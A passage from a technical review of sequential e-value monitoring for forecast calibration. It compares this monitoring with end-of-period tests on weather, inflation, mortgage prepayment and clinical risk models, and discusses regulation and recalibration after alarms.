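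The stable periods are artificial too. Farran's observations before the drift are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, as PITMonitor's guarantee requires. Real streams have seasons, holidays and changes of equipment. Xu tested one such violation by adding a curve to the relationship between stated and true log-odds and letting the average score drift. In the harshest setting, the alarm rate over 120 months rose from 4.2% to 7.8% for a slope at the edge of the acceptable range.

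A simulation like this can measure the damage from a fault that someone has thought of, but not how likely that fault is. The best monitor for a weather service depends on whether its forecasts are most likely to develop a constant bias, a seasonal bias or intervals that slowly become too narrow. The service has to use its own past forecasts and outcomes to learn which fault is most likely.

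## Weather and inflation forecasts checked both ways

With recorded forecasts, a researcher can run an end-of-period check and a running e-value on the same outcomes and compare the results. The results can differ because an error reversed or disappeared before the period ended, because the two methods test different claims, or because one is less sensitive to the fault that occurred.

### German weather stations

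Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts at 22 weather stations in Germany. The centre's raw ensembles fitted individual stations poorly. For temperature, wind gusts and precipitation, the e-value against the 24-hour ensembles passed 100 million at every station within 10 to 71 days of betting.

Weather services usually correct such ensembles with a statistical model fitted to past cases, which is called post-processing. Arnold and colleagues fitted their models to data from 2002 to 2008 and tested them from January 2009 to March 2014, at 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead. Three variables, 22 stations and three lead times gave 198 series of nearly 1,900 days each. They used the first 366 days only to estimate the shape of the PIT histogram, so betting on the 24-hour forecasts began in early 2010. For their end-of-period check, they used the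 histogram without a formal test.

For 24-hour wind gust forecasts at Schwerin, in northern Germany, the e-value was above 10 million at the end of 2011. By Ville's inequality, a calibrated forecaster has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of ever reaching that level. By March 2014, the e-value was close to zero and the histogram looked close to uniform, so anyone who checked only then would have thought the forecasts were calibrated.

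The forecasts were biased for the whole period, but the bias changed direction in late 2011. Until then, the monitor estimated the bias from past PIT values and bet on it continuing, and its e-value grew. After the reversal, the estimate still relied on three years of the old error, so the monitor kept betting in the wrong direction and the e-value lost all its earlier gains. By March 2014 the record contained roughly 1,100 days from before the reversal and 800 from after it, and the two biases nearly cancelled in the pooled histogram.

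Arnold and colleagues picked Schwerin from 198 series as an illustration. The p-value is about 0.00002 even after a Bonferroni correction for all 198, so that selection can't explain the result.

Planned yearly tests would probably have found the same bias by 2011. The evidence grew 10-million-fold in about two years, or 2.2% a day. For normal forecasts, an ideal bet would increase the evidence at that rate if the bias were about 0.2 standard deviations, which shifts the PIT distribution by up to 8.4 percentage points. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on one year of data, with alpha divided among five years, rejects at 8.5 points. Each yearly test would therefore have had roughly an even chance of detecting the bias, and there would have been three tests up to 2011. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the data by year or season doesn't require e-values. The monitor's advantage is that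 nobody has to guess the right split in advance.

On the island of Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than the 24-hour forecasts suggested. The pooled histogram showed this bias, but the running e-value also showed when it occurred. The e-value usually rose in the first half of the year but not in the second, and separate estimates confirmed that the bias occurred only from January to June. The post-processing model already had separate parameters for April to September and October to March, but both periods mix biased months with calibrated ones. Engineers could use the e-value's seasonal pattern to choose a better split.

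At Mannheim, the forecast distributions for precipitation 48 hours ahead were too narrow throughout. The e-value grew steadily to about 100,000, which is still significant after correcting for the lag and for all 198 series. The final histogram showed the same fault, so the main benefit a monitor could have offered was an earlier warning.

The two checks agreed in many other cases. Across the German stations, final e-values tended to be larger where the histogram was further from flat. Allen and colleagues found similar agreement for wind-speed maps of central Europe, using 1,045 pairs of five-day forecasts and observations. The rank histograms and the e-values both showed that the raw ensemble and two post-processed versions underestimated how closely neighbouring points resemble each other. Neither check found a fault in the forecasts of how much wind speed varied across the map.

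### One year of daily temperatures

Valentin applied several tests to 365 forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature, made at one station in 2016. A regression on the previous 30 days produced a normal distribution for each day, with an average standard deviation of 3.2°C. The tests reached different verdicts:

| Test | Claim under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on PIT values, at the end | The PIT values are uniform | Rejects, p = 0.001 |
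| One-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov on folded PIT values, at the end | The intervals are wide enough at every level | Passes |
| Coverage at 18 levels with Bonferroni, at the end | Coverage is correct at each level | Rejects, but passes with a tolerance of 2 points |
| Running e-value for the 90% intervals | The 90% intervals cover at least 90% at every step | Crosses 20 around days 100 to 150, then falls back |

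The first two tests disagree because folding largely hides errors in one direction. Timing can't explain the disagreement, because both tests used the same PIT values on the same date.

Valentin attributes the first rejection to a small bias in the forecast mean, but the average forecast matched the average outcome to within a tenth of a degree. A p-value of 0.001 implies a gap of about 10 percentage points in the PIT distribution, and a constant bias would have to be about 0.8°C to produce that gap. Skewed errors, with many small misses on one side and a few large ones on the other, would fit both facts better.

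The e-value and the folded test give different results partly because of timing. The e-value triggered an alarm in the spring, after a run of misses, whereas the folded test used data from the whole year. They also test different claims, since the e-value focuses on 90% coverage while the folded test checks every level and allows a shortfall of 6.4 points at each.

The coverage tests help separate these explanations. They also ran only once, at the end of the year, and rejected at several high coverage levels. A team could therefore have found the overconfidence without a monitor, but only in December rather than in April or May.

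The comparison also depends on the tolerance. With the earlier factors of 8/9 and 2, the evidence exceeds 20 on day 100 if there have been at least 19 misses, compared with an average of 10 for a calibrated forecaster. A monitor with a 2-point tolerance would need 21 misses. Comparing an e-value without a tolerance with a coverage test that has one would make the monitor look more sensitive than it is.

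### Inflation forecasts in two crises

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* applies both checks to nine models in three economies. Each model forecasts the yearly inflation rate 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The one-month forecasts number 470 for the United States (from 1986), 305 for Switzerland (from 2000) and 175 for the euro area (from late 2010). The fixed check is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all the PIT values at the end. The monitor's bets are beta densities estimated from past PIT values.

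The largest disagreements involve the Bayesian vector autoregressions (BVARs). These models predict each of about 20 economic series from the previous month's values of all of them. The study includes three versions, which differ in their prior assumptions about how strongly the series affect one another. The table shows the range across the three versions:

| Region and horizon | Fixed test, p-value | Highest e-value |
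|---|---|---|
| United States, 1 month | 0.31 to 0.40 | 10²² to 10³⁰ |
| United States, 3 months | 0.07 to 0.09 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ |
| United States, 12 months | Below 0.001 | 10³¹ to 10³⁶ |
| Euro area, 1 month | 0.16 to 0.23 | 10¹⁵ to 10²⁹ |
| Euro area, 12 months | Below 0.001 | 10⁵² to 10⁷⁸ |
| Switzerland, 1 month | 0.86 to 0.97 | 200 to 20,000 |
| Switzerland, 3 months | 0.37 to 0.63 | 1 to 3 |
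| Switzerland, 12 months | Below 0.001 | 3,600 to 39,000 |

In the United States, the evidence against the forecasts rose sharply during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. In the euro area it stayed low for about ten years, then rose sharply during the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022. For one of the three versions, the evidence against the three-month euro-area forecasts had passed the alarm threshold by mid-2021.

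Timing explains only part of these results, although the study presents them as an advantage of sequential testing. The BVARs were overconfident, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak at detecting faults in the tails. With 470 forecasts, it rejects only if the observed and expected cumulative frequencies differ somewhere by more than about 6.3 percentage points. A calibrated forecaster would average 4.7 outcomes outside its 99% intervals, and the probability of 20 or more would be about 1 in 10 million. Yet if 20 outcomes did fall outside, half on each side, the gap in each tail would be less than 2 points.

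The e-value also depends on how far an outcome lies from the forecast mean. With the U-shaped beta density from the earlier temperature example, an outcome seven standard deviations above the mean multiplies the evidence by about 280,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats it almost the same as an outcome three standard deviations above. A fixed test of the 99% intervals might well have rejected the BVARs too.

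At 12 months in the euro area, between 9% and 10% of the BVARs' PIT values were exactly 0 or 1. Standard software rounds the PIT of a normal forecast to 1 only when the outcome is more than about eight standard deviations above the mean. The study leaves out PIT values of exactly 0 or 1 when it computes e-values, so even the e-value of 10⁷⁸ doesn't include the worst misses. E-values this large rule out the stated distributions, but they don't measure how much harm the forecasts would have done.

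One likely cause is that the BVARs calculate uncertainty over several months by adding up the variances of the monthly steps, which is correct only if the errors in different months are independent. If errors persist from month to month, the true spread is wider. The no-change model, which predicts that inflation will stay where it is, takes its spread from its own past errors at each horizon. For 12-month US forecasts, its root-mean-square error was 1.86 percentage points, compared with 1.93 for one of the BVARs, so their central forecasts were about equally good. But the highest e-value was 40 for the no-change model and 3 × 10³⁴ for the BVAR.

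Timing matters more for the dynamic factor model, which summarises the economic series in a few common factors. Its one-month US forecasts had distributions that were too wide in the 1990s, and the evidence rose to nearly 100,000. In the early 2000s the distributions were too narrow. The monitor was still betting on the old fault, so the evidence fell, as it did at Schwerin. The two errors largely cancelled in the final histogram, and the fixed test did not reject at the 5% level. (The study gives the p-value as 0.97 in its text and 0.097 in its table.)

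In the euro area, the same model's one-month forecasts were well calibrated until the pandemic shock and too narrow in 2022 and 2023. The fixed test gave a p-value of 0.82 because it pooled the faulty period with the long calibrated one. The evidence against calibration eventually reached 19 million, but it began to rise only in late 2022, well after inflation had started to surge. The study's claim that the sequential method detects such shocks immediately is therefore too strong in this case.

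The study concludes that simple models often gave the most trustworthy statements of uncertainty. They did much better than the BVARs but would still have raised alarms. At one month, the highest e-values for the no-change model and a simple autoregressive model were about 1,900 and 18,000 in the United States, and 1,200 and 200 in the euro area. Both stayed close to 1 only in Switzerland. The fixed tests did not reject calibration at the 5% level for any of these six sets of forecasts.

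### Where the fixed test rejects and the e-value stays low

The disagreement also runs the other way, mostly at longer horizons. The last column gives the threshold for an alarm at an alpha of 5%, after the correction for lag:

| Forecasts | Fixed test, p-value | Highest e-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no-change, 12 months | 0.003 | 40 | 135 |
| United States, random forest, 3 months | 0.016 | 25 | 60 |
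| Euro area, rolling mean, 12 months | 0.010 | 5.1 | 135 |
| Switzerland, rolling mean, 12 months | 0.004 | 9.3 | 135 |

The rolling mean predicts the average of the last 20 months, and the random forest builds its distribution from weighted past outcomes. The alarm rule uses the average of the sequences' peaks, which can exceed the e-values in the table. That average could not have reached the alarm threshold of 135 for the two rolling-mean forecasts, but the table doesn't rule out an alarm for the two US forecasts.

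Splitting the forecasts by lag substantially reduces the monitor's power here. The euro area has about 165 forecasts at 12 months, so each of the 12 sequences has about 14 outcomes.

However, the overlap between 12-month forecasts also makes the fixed test's p-values unreliable. For the euro-area rolling mean, a p-value of 0.010 corresponds to a gap of about 13 percentage points. If the overlap leaves only 14 independent outcomes, the test should require a gap of about 36 points. The e-value may be low because of a lack of power, but the fixed test's rejection may equally be a false alarm.

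Overlap can't explain the results for the random forest's one-month euro-area forecasts. The fixed test rejected them with a p-value of 0.004. The evidence briefly reached 113, enough for an alarm, but then stayed below 1 for most of the period. It may have stayed low partly because the monitor ignored PIT values of exactly 0 or 1. A random forest produces such a value whenever inflation falls outside the range of the past outcomes it uses, which happened in 11 of 175 months. The forest's root-mean-square error was 1.30 percentage points, about four times that of the simple autoregressive model, so leaving out those months may have hidden some of its worst failures.

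The monitor failed most clearly on another simple model, which uses the last 20 monthly inflation rates as its ensemble forecast. If the model were calibrated, inflation would fall outside the range of those 20 values about 9.5% of the time, or in about 17 of 175 months. In the euro area, this happened in about 80. A binomial test of that count would reject calibration overwhelmingly, but the monitor's highest e-value was 1.0.

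The model's persistence may explain this. Inflation can stay above all its recent values for many months and then below them for many more, so bets that the monitor learned in one run lose heavily in the next. For the one-month forecasts in Switzerland, the evidence against the same model did eventually reach 24 million, although it responded slowly, according to the study.

A falling e-value can mislead in a crisis too. The evidence against the rolling mean in the United States reached 10³⁴ at the one-month horizon, but most of it accumulated in calm periods. It dropped sharply in 2008 and 2009 and again from 2021 to 2023, when the outcomes no longer matched the pattern of errors the monitor had learned. Anyone who took the drop as a sign of better calibration could have trusted the forecasts more just as the economy became harder to predict.

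### Limits of replaying old forecasts

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind real weather or inflation, so a replay can't measure power or the false alarm rate. Even overwhelming evidence may leave the cause unclear. The reversal at Schwerin, for example, could have come from a change in the weather model, the station's instruments or the local wind climate.

The researchers could also see the outcomes when they chose their methods. Arnold and colleagues, for example, used kernel densities, which did better than beta densities on these data. Choosing the better of two valid monitors after seeing the results can at most double the false alarm rate, which hardly matters for an e-value of 10 million but would matter for one of 25.

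The inflation study re-estimated its models each month using only earlier observations, but it took them from datasets published in 2025, which may include later revisions. It also used one autoregressive specification because the selection procedure chose it most often over the whole record, which a forecaster in 1990 could not have known.

Nine models, four horizons and three economies give 108 sets of forecasts, but these are far from independent tests. The same two crises caused most of the BVAR failures, and the three BVAR versions share most of their structure. The results are good evidence that these BVARs were overconfident in those crises, but weaker evidence about how often a monitor would help in the next crisis.

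The forecasters are partly artificial. Arnold and colleagues never refitted their post-processing models after 2008, whereas a weather service would probably have updated them. The inflation study tests its own models instead of central banks' published forecasts.

Nobody acted on any of these alarms, either. If a weather service had corrected the bias at Schwerin in response to the evidence in late 2011, the forecasts from 2012 onwards would have been different. They might have been worse, because the bias was about to reverse and the correction would have added to the new bias.

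## Joining validation and monitoring in lending and medicine

Validation data can supply the three settings a monitor needs before it starts: a baseline that describes the forecaster when it went into use, a tolerance for how far it may fall short of that baseline, and an alternative to bet on. Xu's mortgage study applies the whole process to real loans, but only in a replay of past data.

### Setting the limits for a mortgage model

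Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, publishes monthly records of individual loans. Xu took 50,000 loans from each year between 1999 and 2024, 1.3 million in all, and trained models to predict which borrowers would prepay each month. The main model combines many decision trees. Xu retrains one version every January on the previous ten years of data and leaves "frozen" versions as they were in a given year. The monitors track 20,000 loans a month, of which an average of 1.5%, or about 300, are prepaid.

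The study divides the record into three periods:

- **Commissioning** (2001 to 2003) supplies the baseline.
- **Development** (2004 to 2015) is for trying out the monitors.
- **Holdout** (January 2016 to August 2025) stayed closed until Xu had settled the analysis.

Xu registered these periods, the tolerance and the hypotheses before downloading any loan-level data, so the loan outcomes could not influence the limits.

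The limits concern two numbers that describe how stated probabilities relate to true ones:

true log-odds = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.10, every loan's true odds are 10.5% higher than stated, so a stated probability of 1.5% should be 1.66%. As in the earlier simulations, a slope below 1 means the stated probabilities are too spread out.

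During commissioning, the main model's slope was 0.759 (standard error 0.007). Xu subtracted a tolerance of 0.10 from the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 0.746, to get an alarm boundary of 0.646. If one loan's predicted odds are ten times another's, its true odds are about 5.7 times as high at the baseline slope and 4.4 times as high at the boundary. For the alternative hypothesis, the monitor divides its bet among five slopes between 0.05 and 0.50 below the boundary.

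The baseline slope is well below 1, so the model was already overconfident when monitoring began. The slope monitor tests only for a further decline from that baseline. A lender that wanted a slope of 1 would have to recalibrate the model before using it.

Baselines also need to come from the place where the model will be used. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a model of deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted. For a new group of patients, the 95% prediction interval for that ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that used the average as its baseline could therefore start with a large error in either direction.

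### Separating the slope from the number of prepayments

When mortgage rates fall, prepayments can double without any change in which borrowers are most likely to prepay. Xu keeps such a surge from affecting the slope monitor by taking the month's total as given and betting only on which loans are prepaid.

Suppose a book has just two loans, A and B, and A's stated odds of prepaying are four times B's. Exactly one of them prepays this month. If the slope is 1, the odds that it was A are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the slope is 0.5, the odds are the square root of 4, or 2 to 1, which gives 67%. A bet that the slope has fallen from 1 to 0.5 then has these factors:

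- 0.67 / 0.80 = 0.83 if A prepaid
- 0.33 / 0.20 = 1.67 if B prepaid

If falling rates double both borrowers' odds, the ratio is still 4 to 1, so the factors don't change. The intercept multiplies every loan's odds by the same amount and cancels out. With 20,000 loans and 300 prepayments, the calculation compares the set of loans that prepaid with every other possible set of 300. A recursive formula makes this feasible.

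The product of the monthly factors tests whether the slope has stayed at or above 0.646, with the usual threshold of 20. The 5% limit on false alarms assumes that loans within a month are independent after accounting for their shared rise or fall in odds, and that the relationship between stated and true log-odds is linear. The relationship is only approximately linear here, since a test for curvature rejected linearity at the 5% level in 19 of 116 holdout months for the retrained model, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

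A separate monitor uses the monthly total to test whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. It holds the slope at 1 and allows the intercept to vary between −0.10 and 0.10.

### The results after 2015

In the holdout period, Xu ran both monitors, along with a rule for detecting changes in the slope, on the retrained model and on one frozen in 2015:

| Monitor | Retrained every January | Frozen in 2015 |
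|---|---|---|
| Level outside tolerance | Alarm in January 2018 | Alarm in January 2018 |
| Slope below 0.646 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Change in slope | Upward, August 2019 | Downward, April 2018 |

The level monitor is a restarted sum with a threshold of 20, which guarantees an average of only 20 months between false alarms. A first alarm in the 25th month is therefore weak evidence by itself. However, the sum was above 20 in 69 of the 116 months for the model retrained annually and in 70 for the frozen one, which makes a lasting problem with the level much more likely, and one that retraining did not prevent. In the development period, the monitor had raised an alarm in the first month for four of six models, so a lender using this tolerance can expect to adjust the level often.

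If the true odds are 30% higher than stated for every loan, the team makes that adjustment by adding 0.26, the natural logarithm of 1.3, to every stated log-odds. The order of the loans stays the same, and the team doesn't have to retrain the model.

If the slope changes, the team should review the model, because the relationship between its scores and the outcomes has changed. The team could multiply all the log-odds by the new slope, but this can't restore lost information, and it may correct one group while making another worse. For a model frozen in 2003, Xu found slopes of 0.73 for the newest loans and 1.20 for the oldest, so any single multiplier would leave at least one of those groups miscalibrated.

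The change rule starts a new confidence sequence for the slope every month. It signals a change when no single slope lies inside all of them, since that rules out a constant slope. In simulations with a constant slope on the same loan books, the rule gave a false signal within the 116 months in at most 2% of runs for the frozen model and about 3% to 4% for the retrained one. The frozen model's signal in April 2018 is therefore fairly strong evidence of a change.

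The retrained model's "upward" signal is harder to interpret. It came from one month, August 2019, when the lowest plausible slope was 0.932, just above the 0.916 upper limit of an earlier sequence. But the average slope fell slightly, from 0.954 before that month to 0.927 from then on. A team should estimate the slope over a longer period before acting on the direction of such a signal.

The frozen model's slope changed without setting off the tolerance alarm because the boundary was generous. Its fitted slope for the whole holdout period was 0.760, almost the same as the baseline from 2001 to 2003. The retrained model had done better by then, with a fitted slope of 0.875 over the development period. A boundary 0.10 below 0.875 would be 0.775, slightly above the frozen model's slope, so a more recent baseline could have changed the test's result.

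Some of the analysis also changed after registration. Xu had registered a restarted sum as the main slope test and predicted that it would raise an alarm for frozen models but not for the retrained one. It did so in the development period, but in the holdout it raised no alarm for either. The product in the table replaced the sum as the main slope test only after the outcomes were available. Both tests gave the same result in the holdout, so the switch didn't create it.

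The monitors are more informative than AUC, which many lenders watch. AUC is the probability that a random loan that prepays scores higher than a random loan that doesn't. Xu simulated months using the real loans and the real number of prepayments but kept the slope constant. These simulations reproduced 78% of the variance in the retrained model's monthly AUC during development (57% to 100%) and 70% in the holdout (48% to 100%), though these uncertainty ranges are wide. Most of the variation in a lender's monthly AUC could therefore occur without any change in the slope.

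It is less clear whether a falling slope costs a lender much money. Adding the slope evidence to the error in level explained at most another 2.1% of the variance in the errors for the highest-scoring tenth of loans. Xu also planned to measure errors in predicted cash flow but did not.

### Calibration drift in hospitals

Clinical models have the same two faults, and the fault in the level of predicted risk is especially well documented. In a study summarised by Van Calster and colleagues, Davis and co-authors built models to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, using admissions from 2003, and followed them until 2012. The rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Their ability to rank patients hardly changed, with an AUC of about 0.75 throughout. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven modelling methods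 on veterans' admissions and reports that calibration deteriorated for all seven, although random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By 2011, there were 0.37 deaths for each one predicted. With nearly 30,000 operations a year, an ordinary test would have detected the fault in the first year, so the surgeons needed an updated model more than a better test.

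Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a model that the US veterans' health service uses to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. They recalculated its scores for more than 5 million patients in each year:

| Year of the score | Average predicted risk | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
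| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% |

The model was close to calibrated on average until the pandemic, when the outcome rate fell by about a fifth but the predictions did not fall with it. If every patient had the average risk, a monitor betting on the correct new rate would need only about 3,300 patients to reach an e-value of 20. The main delay would be the 90-day wait for outcomes.

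Kolla and colleagues estimate that the drift added 18,288 false positives among the patients whom the model ranked in the top tenth. Correcting the level would not have removed them, because the service flags a fixed share of patients by rank, and subtracting the same amount from everyone's log-odds leaves the ranks unchanged. When fewer patients have the outcome, more of that fixed share must be false positives. To reduce false positives, the service would have to rank patients better or flag fewer of them.

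A more detailed record comes from Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, who followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds during that time. The last two columns of the table give the delay before outcomes become available and the alarm boundary that Xu's rule would set, which is the lower end of the validation interval minus 0.10:

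| System | Slope at validation | First 6 months | From month 6 | Outcome delay | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1 to 3 days | 0.87 |
| B: sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 3 to 14 days | 0.83 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.86 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 7 to 30 days | 0.87 |

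All four slopes fell in the first six months, but none fell below its boundary. Later, the slopes for systems A and B were far below their boundaries, system C's was too close to its boundary to classify, and system D's was still within tolerance. A tolerance of 0.10 would therefore have separated the systems that needed attention from the one whose slope had fallen only moderately.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates before the ability to rank patients does. This fits A and B, whose AUC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, but not D, whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 over the same period while its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1.

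The cause is also uncertain. Slopes fell as more of the models' inputs went missing, including recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, and Kopanitsa suggests monitoring missing inputs as an early warning. But A and B are also the systems that prompt staff to act urgently, and treating high-risk patients successfully would lower the slope even if the model correctly predicted their risk without treatment. Checking for missing data takes little effort and is worth doing in either case. Outcome delays of a few weeks would not have prevented a calibration monitor from working here, because the slopes fell over many months.

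### Monitoring in current practice

These hospital studies are retrospective, but *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes monitoring during a trial of a health app whose algorithm learned from each participant's data. The team checked that the algorithm updated on schedule, two and four months after each participant joined, and separately assessed its calibration. Through these checks, the team found a fault that it could fix before the trial ended.

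Proposals for routine use often use simple limits. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends checking a mortality model's intercept, slope and ratio of observed to expected deaths every quarter, and recalibrating if any of them moves outside a preset tolerance. *A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* suggests recalibrating when the ratio of observed to expected events drifts by 20%.

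The false alarm rate of a 20% limit depends on the number of events. These are approximate rates for a calibrated model, assuming that patients are independent:

| Expected events per quarter | False alarm rate per quarter |
|---|---|
| 25 | 30% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 400 | 0.01% |

A hospital with 100 expected events a quarter would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. A small clinic using the same rule would recalibrate in response to noise almost every year. A national service could use a much tighter limit. A team can instead choose its false alarm rate first and then calculate the limit from its own volume of cases.

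*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies a cumulative sum chart to the stated probabilities of a neural network that classifies images, to show whether and when they become miscalibrated. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses a validation set to decide which outputs a hospital can accept without a clinician's review. It certifies each level of automatic acceptance with a one-sided 95% confidence bound. It also warns that this certificate can't replace monitoring errors after launch and that one hospital's thresholds can't simply be transferred to another.

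Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, leave language models out of their proposals because they consider monitoring unsolved even for ordinary predictive models. The tests for yes-or-no outcomes that apply to default probabilities could in principle also apply to a language model's stated confidence, provided someone checks whether each answer was correct. Checking may be expensive, and the monitor would measure calibration only on the kinds of question that people check.

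### What regulators ask for

In the euro area, large banks need approval from the European Central Bank (ECB) to use their own credit-risk models when calculating how much capital they must hold. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) make banks' validation reports part of its continuing supervision of these models. According to EAPB, an association of public banks, the ECB's guide requires banks to repeat certain in-depth analyses every three years and to carry out a new initial validation after every material change to a model. Management Solutions, a consultancy, also lists a three-year cycle for validation and audit in its summary of the guide's June 2026 update.

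The guide now covers machine learning. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025) reports that banks must be able to explain such models adequately and show that the models' performance justifies their complexity.

A three-year cycle doesn't determine the false alarm rate of any checks a bank runs in between, so the bank has to set that rate itself.

Dolin and colleagues report that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical software emphasises "statistically valid" monitoring of performance in real use. That phrase alone doesn't specify how often a hospital may test or what total false alarm rate it may accept. They also cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

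They propose using formal tests to compare data from before and after release, with a tolerance that reflects a clinically meaningful loss of performance. This would make the error rates explicit. They mention repeated looks at the data and e-value methods, but most of the tests they list, such as the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, are valid for only one look.

The EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. To turn any such duty into a statistical guarantee, a provider has to specify the claim being tested, the tolerance, the total false alarm rate and the period it covers.

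### After an alarm

An alarm shows that something is probably wrong but not what to change. The team should first check the data, because missing laboratory values or a change in how staff record outcomes can look like a fault in the model. It can then estimate the intercept and slope, overall and for important subgroups, and find out whether using the model has changed the outcomes. Meanwhile, it may need a fallback. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* recommends returning to full clinician review when errors increase.

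The data that trigger an alarm usually exaggerate the fault, because monitors tend to stop when chance has made the forecaster look worse than it is. For example, if the earlier monitor for 90% intervals raises its alarm on the 20th forecast, 7 of the 20 intervals must have missed. A team that recalibrated on those forecasts would estimate a 35% miss rate, even if the true rate were 20%, and would make the intervals too wide. It should estimate the correction from later outcomes, or at least include them.

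*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with the smallest repair, a new intercept and slope, then partially or fully retraining the model only if necessary. A new intercept needs relatively little data. For rare events, its standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. Estimating the intercept to within 0.10 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 385 events, or less than six weeks of prepayments in Xu's loan book. In the simulated loan book, estimating the slope with the same precision would take about 430 events.

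Even a correct repair is risky if the cause is temporary. In the veterans' data, lowering the log-odds by roughly 0.23 would have corrected the average prediction in 2020. If admissions later returned to their old rate, the same correction would make the model underestimate the risk. The monitor can't show whether the cause will last, so the team has to judge that itself.

The repaired model needs a fresh validation set, which the team can build before deploying it. The team can reserve some of the cases that arrive after the alarm, apply the repaired model to their original inputs, and compare its forecasts with the outcomes. If outcomes take 90 days to observe, this still takes at least three months from the first reserved case.

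The new validation then supplies a new baseline, tolerance and alternative, and the monitor restarts with evidence of 1. Restarting is particularly important for a slope monitor because retraining can change the scale of the scores. Xu shows that doubling every log-odds halves the slope and triggers the change rule in the same month, even though the loans stay in the same order.

Resetting the baseline with each new version can also let small declines add up. If each version's slope may be 0.10 lower than the last, the slope can fall from 1.00 to 0.70 over three versions without an alarm. The team can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum slope for all versions.

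The team must also restate the false alarm rate. A 5% limit on each version allows up to a 50% chance of at least one false alarm over ten versions. If the team wants a 5% limit for the whole series, it can give version number k a share of 5%/(k(k+1)). The first three versions then have limits of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, with thresholds of 40, 120 and 240. At a threshold of 240, the interval monitor takes about 123 forecasts to detect 80% coverage, instead of 68. A team that keeps the 5% limit for each version, or controls the average run length, should report which guarantee it is using.
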